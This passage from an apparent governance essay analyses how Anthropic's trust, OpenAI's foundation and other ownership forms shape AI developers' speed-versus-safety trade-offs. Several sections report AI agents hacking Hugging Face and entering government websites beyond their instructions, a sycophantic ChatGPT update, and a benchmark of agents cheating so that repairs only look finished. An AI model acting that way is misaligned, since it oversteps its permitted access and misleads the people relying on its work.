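The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders' share decides those seats. Any four of the seven founders can direct its votes, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If the founders cannot form a majority, Lichtenberg writes, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

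The founders together own about 10% of Anthropic. If they give away everything they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the general vote. Studies of other companies linked a wide gap between voting power and ownership to higher executive pay and worse acquisitions. At most of those companies, however, no separate body chose a majority of the directors.

The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

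The trust has only indirect power over a particular release. According to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) by loops, a pseudonymous writer who read the certificate of incorporation then in force, describes a narrower power. Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and the trust could then try to stop them through its directors. A trustee who objects to a release would therefore have to persuade the directors or replace them, whereas OpenAI's committee can block a release itself.

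In early October 2026, the trust had not even chosen a majority of the sitting directors. One of its four seats had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. According to loops, the certificate lets the chief executive break a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. Until the trust filled the seat, Dario Amodei, the chief executive and one of the shareholder-elected directors, could therefore have won a vote with the support of the other two.

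### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic has always allowed for the trust turning out badly. Its 2023 account of the design, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, calls the trust an experiment and describes "failsafe" rules that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an entry in Longterm Wiki, which uses AI to check its entries against documents, puts the threshold at 85% of voting power from November 2025, up from 75%. The entry also describes a second route, in which the trustees could agree to changes with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the right to elect most of them.

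Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would presumably do so through their Class E shares, which carry votes on limited matters.

On that reading, the power to overrule the trust has moved from a broad group of stockholders to people who work at Anthropic. Outside investors have also lost influence in other ways. Without the founders, they can win at most 49.9% of a general vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, according to Zinner, but they hold it as Class N stock, which carries no general vote.

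The change protects the trust when investors want to hurry and the founders want to wait. Before it, investors angry about an expensive delay might have assembled a large enough majority to abolish the trust. But the change weakens the trust when the founders want to hurry, because they would need only the employees' support to overrule it. Both groups have a great deal of money in Anthropic's shares. However, many employees joined because they worry about AI's dangers, so their support is not certain. A public vote to overrule the trust would also embarrass a company that presents itself as careful.

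Until the listing, outsiders could not judge these rules because the trust agreement was secret. Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

### What guardians stand to gain and lose

Like the managers of a mutual thrift, trustees and foundation directors gain no money when a risk succeeds. Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, but its directors cannot keep the proceeds. However, mutual managers were careful largely because they would lose a comfortable full-time job if the thrift failed. Most trustees and foundation directors have careers elsewhere and would lose mainly influence and reputation.

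A guardian who opposes the leader can also lose their position. In the release example, rushing has a 20% chance of destroying the company. Suppose a guardian values the position at J and preventing the release's expected harm at H. Blocking the release carries a chance r that leaders and staff revolt, force the guardian out and release the model anyway.

value of blocking = (1 − r) × J − r × H

value of allowing = 0.8 × J − H

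A guardian who cares only about the position (H = 0) blocks the release when r is below 20%, and one who cares equally about the harm (H = J) blocks it when r is below 60%. Even a fairly conscientious guardian will allow the release if a revolt seems likely enough, so the legal power to block a release may have little effect at a company whose staff could easily leave.

Guardians also need to know which releases are dangerous, and they depend on the company's leaders for most of that information. The example developer should rush a release only when its chance of failure is below about 9%, if everyone's gains and losses are counted. Suppose some releases have a 2% chance of failure and others 20%, but leaders describe them all as safe, so the guardians know only the average chance.

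| Share of releases that are dangerous | Average chance of failure | What uninformed guardians do | Their mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in four | 6.5% | Allow every release | They allow the dangerous ones |
| One in two | 11% | Block every release | They block the safe ones |

Better information would prevent both mistakes. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic's trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse in some circumstances, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. To use these broad rights, trustees have to know what to ask for.

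Leaders also have some influence over who the guardians are. Under the 2023 terms, Anthropic's trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing a new trustee. The final prospectus requires them to notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, which would exclude an executive, but KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over its board.

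A trustee may also hope to work for the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, became a trustee in January 2026. By August he had left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee. But trustees who see that they can move into a senior job, which might come with shares, have a reason to stay on good terms with management. A rule that made former trustees wait several years before joining the company would weaken this incentive.

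### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its greatest power, which was to dismiss the chief executive. The board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, and investors, including Microsoft, had no vote on it. On November 17, the other four directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman resigned in protest the same day.

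Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Almost all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

Employees also had a pending share sale to protect. Suppose an employee planned to sell $1 million of shares and thought the sale was certain if Altman returned but only 25% likely otherwise. His return would then raise the employee's expected proceeds by $750,000. Signing the letter carried little risk, since Microsoft was offering work to anyone who left. Loyalty to Altman was another reason to sign.

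Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and the share sale went ahead early in 2024. The directors had complete formal control over who led OpenAI, but their decision failed because the staff could leave, another company was ready to hire them, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them.

The directors' motives remain in dispute. Fried and Reiter think they acted partly for reasons of safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events concluded in March 2024 that the directors acted because trust between them and Altman had broken down, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch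 from Twitter. If she is right, the two explanations overlap, because a board needs to be able to trust what the chief executive tells it to judge whether a release is safe.

### Ben & Jerry's and the danger of doing too much

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can be too active, because nobody can hold them to account and they bear none of the financial cost of a mistake. People more often worry that guardians will be too weak. Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which the consumer-goods company Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to give independent directors, who chose their own successors, the power to protect the brand's "social mission" even against Unilever's wishes.

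For about twenty years, the two sides settled their differences in private. In July 2021, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because they considered those sales inconsistent with the mission. Several American states sold their investments in Unilever, customers organised boycotts, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently, so the directors had helped to bring about the opposite of what they wanted. In 2025, Unilever separated from its ice-cream business.

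Fried and Reiter also count the resignation of Unilever's chief executive and the loss of billions in market value among the consequences. Other events probably contributed to both. In early 2022, for example, Unilever angered many shareholders with a failed attempt to buy drug maker GSK's consumer-health business.

A loss to investors is not in itself evidence that guardians have failed. In the release example, a guardian who blocks the rush costs investors 4 on average and spares outsiders an expected loss of 40, which is exactly what a guardian is for. It is a more serious objection that intervention can leave the public worse off. Suppose a block holds with probability s. If it fails, staff move to a less careful rival, and the expected harm rises from 40 to 80. On average, blocking helps outsiders only if:

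s × 40 > (1 − s) × 40

The guardian needs a better than even chance of success. If a failed attempt raised the expected harm only from 40 to 50, a chance above 20% would be enough.

Fried and Reiter see the same two failures at OpenAI in 2023. The directors nearly destroyed the value of the investors' stakes, and several researchers with a reputation for caring about safety, including Sutskever and Mira Murati, later left and started competing companies. OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result. But nobody knows how it would have developed if the board had done nothing, or whether the researchers would have stayed. Their new companies might also be more careful than OpenAI, in which case the public may have benefited from their leaving.

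The events of 2023 show that guardians without a financial stake will sometimes take drastic action, and that staff can defeat them even when they have full legal authority. Those events are a poor guide to what happens when a guardian blocks a single model, because employees may fight harder to keep a popular leader than to keep a launch date. Kolter testified that his committee twice requested delays and met no resistance, which suggests that smaller interventions can succeed.

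### The danger of doing too little

Fried and Reiter expect Anthropic's guardians to cause less trouble than OpenAI's because investors could use a "kill switch" to remove them. They wrote before the October filing gave founders and employees the leading role, but a threat of removal from inside the company should also discourage the trustees from both justified and foolish interventions. In the guardian's calculation above, easier removal raises r, which makes blocking a release less attractive whether or not the release is dangerous.

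Critics feared such weakness long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It also noted that, under Morley and colleagues' description, the company and large stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. Investors could therefore go to court over the trustees' conduct, while members of the public could not.

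The trust's membership has also moved away from technical AI safety. The first five trustees, whom Anthropic's board chose in 2023, included Paul Christiano, the founder of a research group that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. By October 2026, the only one of the five left was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation. The other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

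The trustees' limited experience of AI safety may matter less than it seems, because their main job is to choose directors, and a former central banker has experience of resisting pressure from markets. But trustees without a safety background will find it harder to notice when management's account of a model leaves something out, and they can hire advisers to help only if they realise they need them.

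Outsiders can't easily tell whether a guardian that has never blocked a release is weak. It may be powerless, or leaders may never propose a dangerous release because they expect the guardian to refuse. People could begin to tell the difference if the trust and OpenAI's committee published their disagreements with management, even a year or two later. Anthropic says that it does not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, and mentions catastrophic risks and protection against hostile governments as the trust's proper concerns, so disputes about those would be the ones to publish.

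### Foundations that own companies

Foundations have controlled large businesses in northern Europe for generations. Researchers call them industrial foundations. In Denmark, for example, they control the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Like OpenAI's foundation, an industrial foundation usually has a board that chooses its own members, and no outside owner can dismiss them. Many of these foundations spend the dividends they receive on science or charity.

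Studies by the Danish economist Steen Thomsen, and by Herrmann and Franke in Germany, found that foundation-owned companies were on average about as profitable as others, or slightly more so. Economists who follow Fama and Jensen's reasoning would expect such companies to be badly run, since nobody with a large personal stake supervises the managers. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from several countries, describes the form as financially sustainable but dependent on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

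*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018), the research most relevant to risk, compared Danish foundation-owned companies with companies that had other kinds of owners. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote a 40-year survival rate of about 60% for foundation-owned companies, compared with 10% for other companies.

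Low borrowing makes the value of the owners' stake in a company steadier, even if its business is no safer. Suppose two companies each have assets of 100, and one has borrowed 60 while the other has borrowed 20. If their assets lose a tenth of their value, the first company's owners lose 25% of their 40, and the second company's owners lose 12.5% of their 80. The company with less debt can also more easily pay for a delay or survive an expensive mistake.

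The lower turnover of managers could help or harm safety. A chief executive who does not fear dismissal after a bad year can more easily postpone a product, but a reckless one may stay too long.

As with thrifts, ownership may not have caused these differences. A founder usually gives a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, and companies that fail early never get the chance. Suppose a quarter of all new companies survive their first 20 years, and 40% of those survive another 20. The survival rate over 40 years is then:

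0.25 × 0.40 = 10%

If 10% of new companies reach the age of 40, but 40% of those that reach 20 do, the age at which founders donate their companies can distort a comparison of survival rates. If founders donate only 20-year-old companies, foundation-owned companies will appear to reach 40 four times as often as new companies, even if the foundations do nothing for them. A founder who prefers steady growth to a quick sale may also have built a cautious company before donating it.

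Some of the money for the research also came from organizations with an interest in the results. Thomsen and colleagues added in a *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, had helped pay for the project. This is a reason for some caution, but not for dismissing the results, because the grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' freedom and the results agree with earlier studies.

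Foundation control does not have to limit growth as strictly as mutual ownership does. In 2013, the Carlsberg Foundation changed its charter so that it only had to keep 51% of the votes in the brewer, according to its *Ownership of Carlsberg A/S*. Carlsberg could then raise more money by issuing shares while the foundation stayed in control. Anthropic goes further, because its trust needs no economic stake to elect most of the board, however many shares the company sells.

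That also makes the Danish evidence a better guide to OpenAI than to Anthropic. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk and depends on the company's success to fund its grants, much as the OpenAI Foundation depends on its 26% of OpenAI. Such a foundation has a financial reason to keep the company in business, but even with a horizon of centuries it may want the company to move faster when a competitor is winning. Novo Nordisk lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs, and its share price fell by more than half from its 2024 peak. In May 2025 it announced that its chief executive would leave, and his successor took over in August. That autumn, seven directors decided to leave after a dispute with the foundation over how much of the board to replace. The foundation's chair, who said the board had reacted too slowly to changes in the American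 market, took over as the company's chair.

Bosch, the German engineering company, is probably the closest European parallel to Anthropic. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of its capital but has no votes, while a separate trust with almost no capital holds 93% of the votes. In 2019, German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for failing to supervise staff who had supplied engine software that carmakers used to cheat on diesel emissions tests. The trust had no financial reason to want those sales, but the pollution affected people outside the company and did not threaten Bosch's survival. Thomsen and colleagues' measures of borrowing, turnover and survival would not have revealed the pollution.

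## How developers have traded speed against safety so far

Mission guardians now oversee two of the leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies publicly slowed their most advanced work for safety in 2026, OpenAI in August and September and Anthropic in November. The table compares developers' conduct with what we would expect from their ownership.

| Ownership form | Developer | Prediction | Conduct in 2025 and 2026 |
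|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a rich ordinary corporation | Google DeepMind | Accepts delays easily, unless AI threatens Google's search business | No known training pause; a late safety report |
| Ordinary corporation under one founder | Meta | Follows Mark Zuckerberg's convictions | Held back its largest model because it performed poorly |
| Ordinary corporation under one founder, with less spare cash | xAI | Takes the most risk | No known training pause; a late safety report |
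| Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | OpenAI until October 2025 | The cap restrains hardly anyone | One short delay for safety tests, and at least one hasty release |
| PBC under a foundation | OpenAI since October 2025 | Must put safety first in safety decisions, but its guardians may be reluctant to intervene | Two training pauses and a delayed release |
| PBC with a trust | Anthropic | Free to accept a costly delay if its leaders want one | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

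Developers' record so far broadly fits the predictions, but also fits several other explanations. Any company can promise to be careful, so the best evidence comes from actions that delayed a developer or lost it money or customers.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gives two reasons for slowing down, the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to Axios, the pause covered some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and was to last two weeks.

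OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Three days later, Fortune reported that a watchdog believed OpenAI's latest releases may have violated California's AI safety law.

OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was its second pause in three months.

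On September 28, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later.

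The delayed release deserves more weight than the training pauses, because OpenAI had a nearly finished product and its competitors were still selling theirs. An 11-day pause in training costs much less, especially when computing power is short. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Chips freed from training can serve customers instead, and at such a time the added revenue may cover part of the cost of the pause.

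OpenAI also kept its longer-term goals. Between the two pauses, it published *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports strong progress towards its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but adds that how to proceed must depend on keeping humans in control.

### Why OpenAI has not listed its shares

On September 12, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, calling it "an ill-advised moment" to do so (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He said he was happy to deal with safety, and with how industry and governments could work together, as the leader of a private company. His reasoning is plausible because a private company has no daily share price to fall when it postpones a model.

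OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that advisers recommended a delay because technology shares were volatile and SpaceX shares had done badly since their listing. OpenAI was losing a lot of money, ChatGPT's user numbers had stalled, and Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. These reasons might have been enough for OpenAI to wait even if its leaders had never considered safety.

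Altman had little personal reason to hurry OpenAI's stock market listing. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that he was "0%" excited about running a public company (Fortune, 2025). He owns almost none of OpenAI, so a later listing costs him far less than it costs his staff and investors. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, fell 13% in a day on news that the listing would likely be delayed.

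Anthropic's record share sale two months later suggests that investors would still have bought shares in a leading developer. But Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August, compared with about $40 billion at OpenAI, according to ThePrint. The postponed listing is therefore weak evidence of caution, and much weaker evidence than holding back a model.

### Anthropic's six weeks

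On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve its models' alignment, meaning how well they follow human intentions and values. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

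Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. It had moved dozens in earlier months. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay could last longer if the company is not satisfied by January. Amodei said Anthropic would not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse improved.

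Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will probably do little to slow AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

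Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. By that estimate, if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of very rapid progress, it would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and the group favours a much longer pause.

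A rough calculation suggests that the pretraining delay is cheap for shareholders as well. Suppose the next model would raise Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion by a fifth, and the delay simply moves that increase back by six weeks:

lost revenue = 6/52 × 0.2 × $65 billion = $1.5 billion

At its listing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the loss is about 0.1% of its value. In the release example, owners who wait give up nearly 4% (4 out of 104). The real cost would be higher if customers moved to a competitor in the meantime, and the halt on general releases may cost more than the delay in training.

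A sacrifice this small is a poor test of the PBC form, because an ordinary corporation could easily defend spending 0.1% of its value to stop thieves from copying its most valuable asset.

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that outside pressures sometimes leave it little choice.

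### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares had been trading on Nasdaq for 11 days when Amodei announced the delay. They rose roughly 7% when the market opened that morning, according to Nolan. Shareholders who expected the delay to do serious damage should have sold, so the rise is some evidence against the common fear that investors will punish any developer that slows down.

The delay does not explain the whole rise. At the listing price, 7% of Anthropic is worth about $100 billion, far more than six weeks of extra safety work could plausibly add. Other news was also moving the shares. Over the weekend, people in the industry had shared rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. Anthropic did not confirm the rumours, and some experts thought they were exaggerated, but traders who believed them might have bought the shares.

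Investors may also have already known about part of the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) describes a passage in the prospectus about postponing a new model's pretraining to guard against theft. If this was the same delay, only the details were new on November 30.

Large moves were also normal for such a newly listed stock. Anthropic's shares fell 6% in premarket trading the day after their debut, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). If their daily moves had a standard deviation of 5%, the shares would rise or fall by at least 7% on about one day in six without any special news.

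Amodei's announcement may have helped by giving investors a reason for the delay before they could suspect that the model had failed. That would be harder for a company with a weaker reputation for safety or a less successful current product.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced a comparable pause in training. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk both backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, but endorsing a slowdown requires very little sacrifice.

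In 2025, Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest version of Llama 4, after its engineers struggled to make it good enough. This was a commercial decision about a disappointing product, which shows that a delay is not necessarily a safety measure.

Google and xAI released important models before publishing the usual reports on their safety tests. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three weeks after the model became available in March 2025. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August. A late report prevents outsiders from checking the tests before the public starts using the model, though it does not prove that the tests were late or poor.

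Google has announced no pauses, but this is only weak evidence that it has not paused, because it can fund a quiet delay from its other businesses and does not need to explain one. OpenAI and Anthropic also have more reason to publicise their caution, since both present it as part of their mission. Announcements may therefore make the companies' behaviour look more different than it is.

### Safety ratings

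Outside experts grade AI developers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They base the grades on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

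The two PBCs received the highest grades, but the index is not an independent test of the effect of their legal form, because the experts consider a company's legal structure when grading it. The index's governance notes describe Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit control at length, but describe Google DeepMind and Meta only briefly as for-profit companies. A developer could improve its grade by adopting an unusual structure without making its releases any safer. Grades also differed more between Google and Meta, both ordinary corporations, than between Google and either PBC.

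For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), the security start-up Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated on their tasks. The table gives some of the results from December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Ownership form | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | PBC | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | PBC | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Ordinary corporation | 8.0% |
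| Grok 4.7 | xAI | Ordinary corporation | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Ordinary corporation | 62.8% |

The PBCs do best again, but the two Google models differ by 54.8 percentage points, which is more than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Both Google models come from the same company, with the same owners and board, so a model's age, size and training can evidently matter more than who owns its developer.

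Customers also notice cheating. A business that pays an agent to repair software will be annoyed to find that the agent only made the repair look finished. Profit alone gives developers a good reason to prevent cheating, so a low cheating rate is weak evidence that a developer would protect outsiders at its owners' expense.

### Other explanations for the pauses

Recent incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses better than its ownership does. The company had been a PBC since October 2025, but both training pauses followed incidents in which its agents had gone where they should not. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, since Amodei denies that an incident caused it, though he may have learned from events elsewhere. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that his view had changed over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing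 so fast since the summer.

Amodei has worked on AI risks since 2016, years before Anthropic existed. He describes the company as an attempt to start a "Race to the Top", in which one careful developer leads others to copy its practices. His convictions probably led both to Anthropic's unusual structure and to the delay. They can also favour speed, because he thinks that a leading company has more influence on others and that democracies must build powerful AI before authoritarian states do.

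But beliefs do not always lead to caution. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and incorporated xAI the same month. DeepMind's founders also worried early about AI's dangers. They asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014, and later spent years negotiating for more independence, which Google refused in 2021. These cases give some support to the idea that ownership matters, because people with similar worries acted differently at different companies. But the people were also very different, and Musk controls xAI, so its owners did not force him to hurry.

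A developer's staff can also influence how it trades speed against safety. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers raised, and several prominent safety researchers have recently broken with Anthropic. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may praise such practices just to fit in. If the PBC form attracts careful people who then press for delays, ownership has an indirect effect that would disappear if those people left.

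The companies' positions in the race only partly explain their decisions to pause. A developer with a comfortable lead can wait without falling behind, which fits Anthropic. But OpenAI paused first, even though it was behind in revenue and had more reason to hurry. Altman did want other developers to pause too. According to Siddiqui, he raised the idea of a joint pause at a staff meeting.

Political pressure and publicity are harder to dismiss. OpenAI announced the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were to meet President Trump at the White House. Anthropic made its announcement in an essay proposing new laws, less than two weeks after more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days before that, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. Public anger has also been directed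 at Altman personally. ThePrint reports that attackers threw a Molotov cocktail at his home in spring 2026, and that someone fired a gun at it within two days.

Even if a company delays a model mainly for publicity, the model still comes out later. But such delays are likely to be short and visible, and to become rarer when politicians and journalists lose interest.

### Too few companies to isolate ownership

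Of the five developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, two are public benefit corporations (PBCs), and the same two announced training delays. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five, so if the delays were random and unrelated to ownership, they would still fall on exactly these two one time in ten. If there were ten developers, four of them PBCs, the chance of four random delays falling on exactly those four would be one in 210.

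Studying more companies would not solve the problem that founders choose their company's legal form. Suppose founders who worry about safety always set up public benefit corporations (PBCs) and pause 80% of the time, while other founders set up ordinary corporations and pause 20% of the time. Pauses will be four times as common at PBCs even if the legal form has no effect. The thrift studies had the same problem, even with hundreds of firms.

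The two PBCs also have more in common than their legal form. Both have a mission guardian, a founding story about safety and many employees who worry about AI. Both also faced strong public criticism in the months before they slowed down. With only five companies, no statistical method can separate the effects of all these features.

xAI's history shows how little a legal form may matter inside a company. A year after dropping its benefit-corporation status, it was still describing itself as a Nevada benefit corporation in its lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Future of Life Institute. If the status had influenced xAI's decisions much, its lawyers would presumably have noticed that it was gone.

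### OpenAI before and after October 2025

OpenAI's change from a capped-profit company to a public benefit corporation is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of how ownership form affects risk-taking. The founders, the leader and much of the staff stayed the same, so differences between companies cannot distort the comparison.

OpenAI's record under its profit cap was mixed. In April 2025, it released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, even though some testers had felt that something was wrong. It withdrew the update within days. That July, Altman postponed the release of a model that anyone could download, saying it needed more safety tests. OpenAI released it on August 5, a little over three weeks later.

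OpenAI did not become more cautious immediately after changing its ownership form. In early December 2025, about five weeks after the restructuring, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released a strong new model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. It first paused training in August 2026, almost ten months after the restructuring but only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

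OpenAI's restructuring changed too much at once to isolate the effect of its new ownership form. It replaced the profit caps and gave the directors a stricter duty on safety. It also made it easier to raise money and opened the way to a stock-market listing (Fortune, 2025). Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. Some of these changes should make a developer more careful and others less, so even if OpenAI's conduct clearly changed, we could not tell which of them mattered.

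Meanwhile, models became much more capable, agents caused serious incidents and governments began to pay closer attention. To allow for these changes, OpenAI can be compared with a similar developer that kept its legal form, as Hausman did with nuclear reactors. Anthropic was a PBC with a trust both before and after October 2025, and it also slowed down in 2026. Whatever led Anthropic to slow down may also have influenced OpenAI, regardless of OpenAI's new legal form. But Anthropic is only one company, and it went public 11 days before it announced its delay.
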